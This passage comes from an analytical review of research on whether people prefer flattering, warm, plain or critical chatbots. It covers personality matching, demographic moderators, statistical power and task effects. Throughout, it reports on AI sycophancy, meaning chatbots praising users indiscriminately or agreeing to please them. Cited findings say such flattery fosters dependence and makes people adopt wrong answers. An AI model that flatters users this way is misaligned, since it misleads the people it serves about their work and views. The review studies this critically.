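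A second study compared the feedback people asked for with the feedback that motivated them. The 81 participants were students, some of whom regularly took part in environmental groups while others belonged to none. They listed what they did for the environment and chose whether a consultant should tell them about their effective or ineffective actions. Most chose the ineffective ones (92% of the group members and 74% of the others). Two weeks later, the researchers gave them randomly assigned positive or negative feedback on their recycling and asked how much of a possible $25 lottery prize they would donate to Greenpeace.

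| Participants | Average donation after positive feedback | Average donation after negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Not in an environmental group | $8.31 | $1.24 |
| In an environmental group | $2.92 | $8.53 |

Beginners mostly asked for criticism but donated far more to Greenpeace after encouragement. If people learning to code or write behave the same way, a chatbot that gives beginners the harsh feedback they ask for could discourage them. However, donating is very different from practising scales or rewriting a paragraph, and the groups were small.

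Members of environmental groups may differ from other students in many ways besides experience, so Finkelstein and Fishbach changed how experienced people felt. They asked 73 women how often they did their nails, with answer options that made the same habits look either frequent or rare. Every woman led to feel experienced chose to hear what she could improve, compared with 74% of those led to feel like novices. Actual experience was similar in the two groups, so feeling like an expert was enough to make the women more interested in criticism. A flattering chatbot might therefore make some beginners readier to hear criticism by convincing them they are skilled, but Finkelstein and Fishbach did not test this.

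Finkelstein and Fishbach studied only constructive feedback, not flattery. Their positive feedback told people which specific things they were doing well. The results support a chatbot that tells a beginner which three verbs they conjugated correctly, but not one that calls every sentence brilliant. Participants also attributed the feedback to teachers and consultants, and people may care less about a chatbot's approval.

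### When praise seems insincere

In 1997, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass of Stanford University published *Silicon Sycophants*, an experiment on flattery by computers. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or plain feedback. Some of those who got praise believed it reflected their performance, while others knew it was unrelated. Even the second group felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than people who got plain feedback. They reacted much like those who thought the praise was sincere.

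So praise can still please users who know it is automatic, at least in a short session. A user going by Claire describes something similar in TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* (2026). She finds ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust, but its approval still gives her a lift "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Her account matches the split Kwang and Swann found between feelings and judgements.

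For other people, the same discovery ruins the praise. Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT for 73 keywords related to sycophancy and gathered 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. These discussions show how users make the discovery. Some recognised stock openings, such as a compliment on the depth of a routine programming question. Others tested ChatGPT on things whose quality they already knew. One person building a startup gave it weak business ideas, and it approved all of them. Users also put the same request to Claude or Gemini, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed to match their wording.

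Users can use each of these checks to judge how much information the praise contains. If ChatGPT calls both a good plan and a terrible plan excellent, the word doesn't help the user tell them apart. That is a loss for people who want an assessment, but it may not be for people who want cheering up. The checks also give experts another reason to be irritated. When ChatGPT calls a routine question deep, an experienced programmer knows it was routine, but a beginner can't tell and may be delighted.

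Some users objected to the praise because they believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it. One had been confident in a project because of ChatGPT's encouragement, but abandoned the project after concluding that the people-pleasing was deliberate. A user named Luca told TechRadar that the chatbot's encouragement had helped during a bad period at work, but later made him wonder whether it was "love bombing" him. He eventually toned it down in the settings.

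These accounts can't show how many users react each way. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.46% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% positive ones, but they matched posts against lists of keywords and emotional words, a method that can easily misclassify a sarcastic "wonderful". The forum also attracts people with strong opinions about ChatGPT, and the search terms selected those who had noticed its flattery or agreement.

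In Sun and Wang's more direct test, adapting to users' opinions made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic but a complimentary one seem less so. Users may take one sign of eagerness to please as friendliness but see two together as a strategy. This would help explain why Rathje and colleagues' political chatbots could agree with people and still seem unbiased. A chatbot that shares a user's view on gun control seems sensible, and without stock compliments the user has less reason to suspect that it is trying to please.

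### Resistance to blunt correction

Irritation with praise explains only part of the preference for a plain, critical chatbot, because criticism can irritate people even more. In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom of choice is threatened want to restore it, which he called psychological reactance. They may get angry, dismiss the advice or do the opposite. On this account, people object to being pushed, though they may not mind being wrong.

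In *Polite But Boring*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested this on chatbots with 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined they had decided to go against advice they had meant to follow, for example by having a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their mind in a sentence or two. Each participant went through one situation that mainly affected themselves and one that affected society, such as watering the garden with a hose.

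GPT-4o wrote the corrections in one of three styles. A direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not use a hosepipe". A polite one made suggestions and might begin with "I respect your choice". The third let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase". Each person saw only one style. The first four rows of the table are averages on seven-point scales, and the last two are based on people's written answers about whether the reply had affected their plan.

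| | Direct | Polite | Slips and self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| No effect on their plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

All three chatbots disagreed with the user, so the differences in users' reactions come from how they disagreed. The polite one caused the least anger and persuaded the most people. When the direct chatbot told one participant to go to bed, the participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that it was right, and also wrote, "I don't want a technological parent". But anger at even the direct chatbot was only 2.45 out of 7, so strong resistance was the exception.

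The direct chatbot was also an extreme case, because its instructions said it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two were free to explain themselves. The plain critical reply to the freelance designer, by contrast, gives the dates that make the plan risky before it says what to do. Some of the resistance may therefore have been to an unexplained order, and a plain chatbot that gives its reasons might provoke less.

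Cox and colleagues found that many participants considered the polite chatbot bland or scripted, and some wanted it to be firmer. The chatbot with the slips reminded some people of a sarcastic friend and made them feel called out in a way they appreciated. Others found it snarky or felt ashamed. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between avoiding resistance and keeping people engaged. The evidence that politeness makes people less engaged is weaker than the evidence that it avoids resistance, because people rated all three styles about equally for grabbing their attention and making them stop and think. It rests on the polite chatbot's lower surprise ratings and on written comments.

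Reactance may also cause some of the irritation with flattery. One of the questionnaire's three statements about freedom is that the message "tried to manipulate me". A user who thinks a compliment is meant to keep them online might agree with that statement as readily as a user who has been told what to eat. This would explain why the same person can dislike both a gushing chatbot and a bossy one.

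Cox and colleagues also found that some participants wanted a friendly, conversational chatbot, while others wanted a factual one. They connect this difference to whether people think of a chatbot as a companion or a tool. A chatbot's hesitations may sound like personality to someone who sees it as a companion, but they are no use to someone who sees it as a tool. One participant complained that the chatbot was working so hard to sound human that it failed to provide useful information. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar contrast in people's reasons for choosing a chatbot, with some wanting to feel understood and others wanting objective advice.

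The experiment gives no count of the people on each side, and the divide may be partly a reaction to the chatbot they had just used, since people in each group asked for something their own chatbot lacked. Some who got the direct chatbot wanted more friendliness, and some who got the polite one wanted more firmness. The wish for a factual chatbot came up among people who had heard the "ums" and slips. Nobody tried all three, so the experiment can't separate people with a lasting preference for facts from people who were tired of the chatbot they had just used.

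## Whether personality, background or experience predicts the preference

If experts want more criticism than beginners, and people who doubt themselves get less out of praise, a person's experience and personality should help predict which chatbot they will like. Researchers have mostly tested the simpler idea that people like chatbots that resemble them. Psychologists call this similarity attraction when it happens between people.

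Most of this research describes personality with the Big Five traits: openness (interest in new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and hard-working), extraversion (being outgoing and lively), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Some researchers reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability.

### Chatbots that resemble their users

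*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) describes earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether it helps to match a system's personality to the user's. Nass and Lee (2001) found that extraverts preferred an extraverted computer voice, though the effect was weaker in text. Shumanov and Johnson found that customers were more engaged with a service chatbot, and more willing to buy, when its extraversion matched their own. But Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented theirs. Spagnolli and colleagues found no benefit in matching a health assistant's personality to the user's.

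Two studies from Munich tested the idea on text chatbots with scripted replies, before large language models were in common use. In *Examining User Preference for Agreeableness in Chatbots*, Völkel and Kaya (2021) had 30 people ask three chatbots for a film recommendation. The agreeable chatbot responded enthusiastically to users' choices, and the neutral one was polite but did not react to them. The disagreeable one told people who liked comedies, "But you have bad taste."

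Participants rated how much they would like to use each chatbot again, from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for both the agreeable and the neutral chatbot and 1 for the disagreeable one. More agreeable people rated the agreeable chatbot higher (a correlation of 0.47), but with only 30 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Less agreeable people did not like the disagreeable chatbot, although similarity attraction, the idea that people like those who resemble them, predicts that they would. The explanation may be that agreeable people enjoy friendliness more than others do, while very few people of any personality enjoy being insulted.

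*User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 34 people with low, average or high extraversion used three chatbots on their phones for four days each. The chatbots asked about participants' daily stresses and were designed to seem extraverted, average or introverted. Most participants preferred the extraverted chatbot, although they wrote more to the introverted one. Participants did not perceive the introverted chatbot as introverted, so the study could not fairly test whether introverts prefer introverted chatbots.

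*On the Benefits of Directness in Virtual Characters for Motivational Interviews* (O'Mahony, Ennis and Ross, 2024) compared a warm animated interviewer with a direct one. The warm version interviewed about half of the 25 participants about their exercise habits, and the direct version interviewed the rest. The researchers expected people to prefer the warm version, but the direct one got higher average ratings on all eight questions.

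This is weak evidence that people prefer directness. Only the beginning and end of the script differed between the two versions, and only one of the eight differences in ratings was statistically significant on its own. The overall difference was significant in an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as independent, as if 200 people had each answered one question. The preference for directness came mainly from native English speakers and from the eight participants aged 45 or over. Participants' Big Five traits had almost no reliable relation to their ratings.

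Rahman and Desai's own experiment, which they presented at the CHI conference in 2026, is the largest of these studies of similarity. They randomly assigned 150 people to plan a trip to New York with a version of ChatGPT that expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level, with 50 people per version. Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* includes each version's reply to a question about cultural activities in Manhattan. All three suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low version listed them in one plain sentence, the medium version added a few words about each, and the high version began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

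After ten minutes, people rated the chatbot on intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and whether they would adopt it. The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six measures. It clearly beat the high one only on intelligence and likeability, so the evidence against too much expression is weaker than the evidence against too little. Desai attributed the high version's lower ratings to people's dislike of those who try too hard.

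Rahman and Desai also found that people rated a chatbot higher when its personality was closer to their own. A close match on extraversion mattered most consistently. They measured the distance between a person and a chatbot by squaring the gap on each of five traits, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so a smaller distance means a closer match. The table applies this calculation to two imaginary people, assuming that traits are scored from 1 to 5 and that the three chatbots score 1, 3 and 5 respectively on every trait.

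| | Outgoing person | Reserved person |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3 | 2 |
| Agreeableness | 4 | 3 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 | 3 |
| Emotional stability | 3 | 2 |
| Openness | 4 | 3 |
| Distance from the low chatbot | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Distance from the medium chatbot | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Distance from the high chatbot | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Like most people, both are closest to the medium chatbot because most of their scores are near the middle of the scale. If the medium chatbot is better for some unrelated reason, such as giving fuller answers than the low one, closer matches will go with higher ratings across the whole sample even if nobody cares about resemblance. Comparing only people who used the same chatbot avoids this problem. The most convincing evidence for similarity attraction would be reserved people liking the low chatbot more than outgoing people do. Völkel and Kaya looked for a similar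 pattern with their disagreeable chatbot and did not find it.

The similarity studies also provide little evidence about flattery or agreement. Users planning a trip express few opinions for a chatbot to agree with, and in Rahman and Desai's experiment all five traits varied together, so their effects can't be separated. Their results suggest that people like a chatbot to be moderately expressive when it helps them with a practical task.

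### Traits in the larger experiments on agreement

The experiments on sycophantic chatbots involved many more people, and the researchers collected information about their traits. A trait can affect how highly people rate chatbots in general, or how much they prefer one chatbot to another. Suppose agreeable people give an affirming chatbot 6 out of 7 and a disapproving one 5, while disagreeable people give them 5 and 4. Agreeableness then predicts higher ratings but not which chatbot someone prefers, because both groups favour the affirming one by a point. It is a moderator only if that gap differs between the groups.

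The *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports many effects of the first kind. In the live chats about real conflicts, people's attitude towards AI in general strongly predicted their ratings. Their willingness to return to the chatbot was 0.43 points higher for each extra point on the attitude scale. In the same analysis, it was 0.51 points higher when the chatbot took the person's side, so a difference of little more than one point in attitude mattered as much as affirmation. More agreeable people were also more willing to return, by 0.21 points for each point of agreeableness.

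The researchers then tested whether each trait changed the effect of affirmation, both in the live chats and in the imagined-conflict experiment that varied the style of the reply. The traits included the Big Five, age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and attitude towards it. The six outcomes covered opinions of the chatbot, feeling in the right and willingness to repair the relationship.

There were 21 or 22 tests for each outcome in each experiment, about 258 in all. Twelve fell below the usual 5% threshold, close to the 13 or so expected by chance if no trait mattered. Only one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Among people who read about an imagined conflict, an affirming reply did more to convince those with a more positive attitude towards AI that they were in the right. This result did not concern liking, and it did not appear reliably in the live chats.

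Most of the results that failed the correction are probably chance, but two are relevant here. In the live chats, affirmation raised people's willingness to return by 0.33 points less for each additional point of agreeableness. If this is real, it is the opposite of what similarity attraction predicts. Affirmation also raised men's willingness to return by 0.58 points less than women's.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no moderators either. They chose in advance which ones to test, which reduces the risk of picking out a chance result. In one study, 391 people rated the support they got from a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. The difference in ratings between the two chatbots did not depend on how often people used AI or on their relationship to the person they would normally confide in. In a study where 592 people reported what they expected from talking to a friend, partner or relative after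 using the chatbot, their closeness to that person made no detectable difference.

The three-week study of 1,364 people tested whether agreeableness, the strength of people's social networks or their earlier trust in AI advice changed the effects of sycophancy. None of the three did so for any of the four main outcomes, which were how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility, how favourably they compared themselves with others, and how inclined they were to seek advice from AI rather than from people close to them. This is only indirect evidence about who prefers which chatbot, because none of the outcomes was a choice between chatbots and sycophancy had a detectable average effect only on whose advice people were inclined to seek.

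### Gender, age, culture and experience with AI

People often guess that gender predicts the preference, because some earlier research found that women respond more to friendly technology and men judge it more by its usefulness. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NAVI, a chatbot that guided 312 people across a map from a railway station to an embassy. A friendly version encouraged them and sometimes added a local tip, while a direct version gave only brief instructions. Both described the same route, so the friendly version's advantage could not come from agreeing with anyone's opinions.

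Satisfaction with the conversation averaged 101.9 with the friendly version and 95.9 with the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133 (d = 0.36). About 76% of people found the embassy with the friendly version, compared with 62% with the direct one. Women rated the friendly version 6.8 points higher than the direct one, and men rated it 3.9 points higher, a 2.9-point difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.43). Derner and colleagues therefore warn companies against giving women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one, and recommend letting users choose.

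Experience with chatbots predicted satisfaction more strongly. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of how often people used chatbots was associated with 2.6 points more satisfaction with NAVI, although frequent users were less likely to find the embassy. The analysis did not test whether the friendly version benefited frequent users more or less than others, so it can't show which manner suits experienced users.

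*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured how much people relied on a chatbot, not how much they liked it. The 199 participants saw six difficult factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Some saw a warm version, which used emojis and opened each answer with "Amazing question!" The others saw a neutral version, though they still rated its warmth 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

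When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would adopt its answer. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to adopt wrong answers and less likely to check other sources. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced that trust.

People varied widely in how often they checked. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people visited, and found that 82 people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The difficulty of the question had little to do with this. People seem to have already had a habit of checking or not checking, and the chatbot's warmth did not detectably change it.

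Age is the background characteristic with the most support as a predictor of preference. For the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain had with 28 models. They divided participants into 22 demographic groups and compared the groups' ratings on five measures. Disagreement was greatest between age groups, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another.

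HUMAINE had enough participants to detect disagreements that smaller experiments would miss. But it compared whole models, which differ in accuracy, length and other ways besides manner, so it doesn't show that older and younger people want different amounts of warmth or agreement. Two weaker results suggest that older people may want less of both. In the study by O'Mahony and colleagues, the eight people aged 45 or over preferred the direct character, while younger people had no clear preference. In the imagined conflicts of the *Science* paper, affirmation made people more willing to return, but this effect was 0.23 points smaller for every ten years of age. That age difference was not statistically significant after correction, and the live chats showed no clear similar pattern.

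Researchers have hardly tested whether culture predicts the preference. Derner and colleagues, like the researchers who studied agreement, recruited only people in the United States. Derner and colleagues also limited their sample to neurotypical native English speakers, which probably removed some of the variety in how people react to a blunt or effusive manner. O'Mahony and colleagues found that non-native English speakers rated the warm character higher than native speakers did, but only nine of their participants were non-native speakers. They suggest that the warm character's language may have been easier to understand, in which case the difference would not reflect a preference for warmth.

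### Why a moderator is hard to find

The lack of a clear moderator does not show that people are alike, because detecting a moderator takes far more participants than detecting an average effect. Suppose a friendly chatbot raises satisfaction by 6 points on average, 7.5 for women and 4.5 for men. The 3-point difference is an interaction between the chatbot's style and the user's gender. It is half the size of the average effect, and an experiment needs about 16 times as many people to detect it with the same reliability.

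The reason is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. Suppose N people take part, half of them women, and the researchers give half of each sex the friendly chatbot and the other half the direct one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings among people who used the same chatbot.

1. The average of n ratings has a standard error of σ/√n. When one average is subtracted from another, their squared standard errors add.
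2. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people. Its squared standard error is 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.
3. The interaction involves four averages, each from N/4 people. Its squared standard error is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is half as large, the ratio of its estimate to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so reducing the interaction's standard error to a quarter takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

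The results of Derner and colleagues happen to match this example closely.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the friendly style on satisfaction | 6.01 | 1.87 | 3.2 |
| Difference between women's and men's gains | 2.87 | 3.65 | 0.8 |

With 312 people, Derner and colleagues had only about a 13% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between women's and men's gains from the friendly style, if it existed. Detecting such a difference 80% of the time would take about 3,800 people, while about 240 are enough to detect a 6-point average effect that often. These figures use the experiment's standard deviation of 16.55 and count an effect as detected if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The data are consistent with men gaining up to 10 points less than women, or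 up to 4 points more.

The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues would need to be even larger. Sycophancy had only one detectable effect on the main outcomes, and it was small (d = 0.19). By the same calculation, detecting an interaction half that size would take about 14,000 people.

Testing many traits makes differences even harder to detect, because researchers have to correct for the number of tests. In the live chats of the *Science* paper, the difference between men's and women's gains in willingness to return had a standard error of 0.27. To remain significant after correction for the 21 tests of this outcome, that difference would have had to be about three standard errors from zero, or about 0.83 points. This is more than the average effect of affirmation itself (0.61). The experiment could easily have missed a difference that would matter to a company choosing how its chatbot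 talks to millions of users.

These experiments can still rule out a trait that divides people into two opposing groups. If women gained 12 points from the friendly style and men gained nothing, the average effect would be 6 points and the interaction would be 12. The interaction's standard error would also be twice as large, so it would be as easy to detect as the average effect. The range for Derner and colleagues' result stops at about 10 points, so a divide that sharp between women and men is unlikely, at least for people asking for directions. The larger experiments likewise make it unlikely that agreeable people want affirmation while disagreeable people don't.

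### What trait questionnaires may miss

Short questionnaires also make moderators harder to find. The *Science* team measured the Big Five with ten questions, two for each trait, which gives only a rough measure of personality. If half the variation in such a score came from measurement error, any interaction with the trait would look about 30% smaller than it is, and researchers would need twice as many people to detect it.

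Even a precise measure of agreeableness may not predict the preference, because agreeableness concerns how someone treats other people, which may have little to do with how they want a machine to treat them. Researchers could ask more specific questions based on the explanations for why praise pleases or irritates people, such as whether someone sees a chatbot as a companion or a tool, whether they suspect that companies use compliments to keep people online, and how skilled they think they are at the task.

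In Yazan and colleagues' study, standard measures left much of the difference between people unexplained. Trust was the best predictor of whether people checked ordinary websites, and knowledge of chatbots did not reliably improve the prediction. After accounting for both, people still differed widely in how readily they checked. The standard deviation of these remaining differences was about twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in trust (5.33 against 2.72 on the log-odds scale). Because each person faced six questions, the researchers could see that the differences were consistent.

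The same approach could work for preferences about manner. In the choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues, each person chose only once. Researchers could instead have each person choose between unlabelled flattering, neutral and critical chatbots on several occasions, and see whether people keep making the same choice. If they do, their tastes really differ, even if no questionnaire predicts how.

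## How the task and the situation change what people prefer

A person with stable tastes may still want different things from a chatbot in different situations. Someone who has just lost a parent may want warmth, but a week later find the same warmth a nuisance when they are trying to fix a program. Their tastes are stable if they consistently want more warmth, or less, than other people in the same situation.

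Suppose Ana and Ben each rate a warm reply and a plain one out of 100, once while grieving and once while debugging code. The table shows how much higher they rate the warm reply. A negative number means they prefer the plain one.

| | Grieving | Debugging | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −10 | 20 |
| Ben | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben's score minus Ana's | 10 | 10 | |

The change in situation shifts Ana's and Ben's liking for warmth by 20 points each, and the gap between them stays at 10. Ana switches from preferring the warm reply to preferring the plain one, but she likes warmth less than Ben does in both situations. A questionnaire about liking for warmth could predict the gap, but predicting the shift would require knowing the task.

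Now suppose that they react to the situation differently.

| | Grieving | Debugging | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +25 | −15 | 40 |
| Ben | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Ben's score minus Ana's | −20 | +20 | |

Ben slightly prefers the warm reply whatever he is doing. Ana wants much more warmth than Ben when she is grieving and much less at work. Both average +5 over the two situations, so a questionnaire about chatbots in general would show no difference between them, even though their preferences differ by 20 points in each situation.

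The average for each situation is the same in both tables (+15 for grieving and −5 for debugging), so researchers can tell the two cases apart only if the same people give ratings in both situations.

One rating per situation is still not enough, because Ana may have had an unusually bad day when she gave her +25. Each score is the sum of four parts: the overall average, the person's usual difference from other people, the usual effect of the situation, and a remainder. Ana's score for grieving is 5 − 5 + 10 + 0 = 10 in the first table and 5 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 25 in the second. The remainder of 10 could be her own way of reacting to grief, or it could be chance. If she rates the two replies again in a similar situation, only the part due to her own reaction should recur. A study therefore needs to test the same people in several situations, more than once in each. None of the studies below repeated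 the situations, but some did test the same people in several.

### One chatbot for seven uses

In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) had 327 employees of a large technology company set a chatbot's manner for seven uses. For each use, people spent at least two minutes chatting with the chatbot and moving five sliders from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). With empathy at 1, the chatbot ignored the user's feelings. At 3 it acknowledged them and gave minimal support, and at 5 it gave deep, personal support. The personification slider controlled how much the chatbot sounded like a human with opinions and stories, and the sociability slider controlled how much it made small talk and asked follow-up questions.

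People wanted the least empathy for coding (2.14 on average) and the most for wellbeing at work (3.41). For each use, the table shows how much more or less of four qualities people wanted than for coding, after adjusting for gender, age and type of job.

| Use | Empathy | Personification | Sociability | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing at work | +1.27 | +0.76 | +0.87 | +0.32 |
| Customer service | +0.83 | +0.46 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
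| Story writing | +0.72 | +0.92 | +0.93 | +0.86 |
| Scheduling | +0.57 | +0.59 | +0.46 | +0.29 |
| Computer games | +0.40 | +0.67 | +0.65 | +0.76 |
| Finding information | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.40 | +0.12 |

People want different mixes of friendly qualities from a chatbot depending on its use. They wanted a customer service chatbot to acknowledge their feelings but not to joke, and one participant explained that humour made it seem as if a request was being taken less seriously. For a computer game, they wanted more jokes and less sympathy. A single warmth setting that raised or lowered both together would therefore suit neither use well.

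The amount of empathy people wanted varied greatly between situations, but also between people in the same situation. The average of 3.41 for wellbeing has a standard error of 0.07, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.3 across the 327 people. People setting up the same wellbeing chatbot therefore differed from one another about as much as the averages for wellbeing and coding differ. Some wanted less empathy when stressed than others wanted when fixing code. Twelve people rejected empathy for every use, including one who did not want a computer to imitate that side of a human conversation, knowing it wasn't genuine.

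Technical staff, such as software engineers, asked for less empathy than business staff on average across the seven uses (2.55 against 2.77). That gap is about a sixth of the difference between coding and wellbeing. It was no longer statistically significant after controlling for gender, age and use, though the gap in personification remained. Preferences did not differ reliably between men and women or between age groups.

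These results are good evidence that the same people want different amounts of warmth for different uses. They are weaker evidence about real conversations, because the chatbots only demonstrated the sliders and could not solve anyone's actual problem. None of the sliders controlled whether the chatbot agreed with the user, so people who asked for more empathy may not have wanted more agreement.

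### Changing the manner during a conversation

People can also find out what they want while using a chatbot. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 during three six-turn conversations. It had eight sliders: decency, engagement, profoundness (depth), serviceability (helpfulness), vibrancy (liveliness), subservience, neuroticism and instability. People set all eight before they began and could then change one after each reply.

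The tasks were based on three kinds of support. In the informational task, people talked through the stress of a project deadline. In the emotional task, they discussed a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them through their old school. The appraisal task, about judging one's own abilities, put them in charge of a team with one idle member and one stubborn one.

The researchers used a statistical method that groups people with similar settings. The table describes the largest groups before and after each conversation.

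| Task | Most common settings at the start | Most common settings at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | High decency, engagement, depth and helpfulness (51.7%) | The same four plus liveliness (46.7%), or helpfulness and little else (38.3%) |
| Nightmare | High decency, engagement, depth and helpfulness (81%) | The same four (58.3%) |
| Team | Helpfulness and little else (43.3%) | Helpfulness and decency, with moderate depth (58.3%) |

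For the nightmare task, most people wanted an involved, thoughtful partner. For the team problem, the largest group began with a plain assistant, and most ended up with a polite one. For the stress task, almost half finished with a lively, engaged chatbot and more than a third with one that was helpful but otherwise subdued. Everyone in that task had the same scenario and sliders, so the task alone can't explain the difference.

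Across the three tasks, people changed the sliders for engagement and decency least and those for neuroticism, subservience and instability most. In the nightmare conversation they mostly changed instability and helpfulness, whereas in the team conversation they changed subservience, neuroticism and depth, and barely changed instability. Subservience is the trait closest to sycophancy, and people seem to have been less sure how subservient the chatbot should be than how polite.

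Participants also adjusted the chatbot differently depending on the conversation. In the stress conversation, 63.3% kept experimenting and often turned qualities up. In the nightmare conversation, 63.3% moved sliders back and forth in response to what the chatbot wrote. In the team conversation, 48.3% made few changes. However, the paper's discussion contradicts its own count for the stress conversation, describing most people there as settling early and making only small changes. The differences in the settings people chose are therefore more trustworthy than the differences in how they reached them.

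The study probably understates how much the task matters. Its informational task, about feeling overwhelmed and losing sleep, was hardly less emotional than the task about a dream involving a sandwich. A request for a train time or a bug fix would have been a stronger contrast. A quarter of the participants also reported that moving the sliders had little effect, so they may have made some of their changes just to get a noticeable response.

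Even people who wanted a companion disagreed about how it should sound. Some thought a "more rough and honest" chatbot was closer to a real friend, while others found bluntness unpleasant or rude.

### Students, shoppers and travellers

Researchers at the University of Auckland gave students two study assistants. John had a friendly face and casual clothes, and encouraged students with phrases such as "spot on!" Jack wore a business suit and said "correct". When a student struggled, John said the part might be tricky and he was there to help, while Jack said he saw some issues and suggested finding what to improve.

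The University of Auckland's *What do students want from AI chatbots?* (2024) reports that engineering students tended to favour Jack. One took Jack more seriously and noticed that he pointed out things John had missed. Other students preferred John, especially for difficult concepts, and one felt more comfortable exploring hard topics with his encouragement. Some wanted a mixture of the two.

The account doesn't give the number of students or any percentages. John and Jack also differed in face and clothing, so the students may have been reacting to the suit. Even with better numbers, comparing engineering students with others could not show whether engineering problems call for short, direct answers or whether people who like such answers are more likely to study engineering. Having engineering students use both assistants for a calculus problem and for a personal essay would help show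 which explanation is right.

In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) gave 26 people three tasks, which were to plan a holiday in Turkey, choose a smartphone and check claims about a three-day detox diet. Each person used an outgoing chatbot for one task, a careful and methodical one for another and a neutral one for the third. The table shows average ratings of how much people trusted the chatbot and would rely on it.

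| Task | Outgoing | Careful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Choosing a phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Checking a diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

People trusted a different chatbot most for each task. If the task did not affect which style people trusted, a pattern this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). The users' comments suggest why. Follow-up questions helped people who were still working out what sort of holiday they wanted, but annoyed people who wanted a quick phone recommendation. One user of the outgoing chatbot wrote, "For a technical task, I expected more technical dialogue, less emotions." People checking the diet wanted research they could look up.

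Personality mattered too. The more extraverted people were relative to their conscientiousness, the more they trusted the outgoing chatbot over the careful one. This fits the idea that people like chatbots that resemble them, and shows that this preference can exist alongside a strong effect of the task.

However, each average in the table comes from only eight or nine people, most of them young men who studied or worked in computing. Nobody used two chatbots for the same task, so the experiment can't show that the same person would prefer the outgoing chatbot for holidays and the neutral one for phones. The outgoing chatbot's replies were also much longer (146 words on average, against 90 for the careful one and 115 for the neutral one), and people may have been reacting to the length.

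Two requests on the same subject can call for different replies. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how users perceive empathy in chatbots, found that people were frustrated when they asked for facts and got advice. One participant said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* and found that they wanted various forms and levels of empathy, and more control over when a chatbot expresses it. Someone with a medical symptom might want comfort in one message and a list of possible causes in the next, so a chatbot that chose its manner by topic would often get it wrong.

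### When the situation seems to make no difference

The situation has a less consistent effect when people use working chatbots. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments, including one by Cox and Ooi. People looking at screenshots thought a formal chatbot more appropriate than a casual one only when it asked for their medical history. When people used a working chatbot, the casual style seemed warmer, but the researchers found no other difference.

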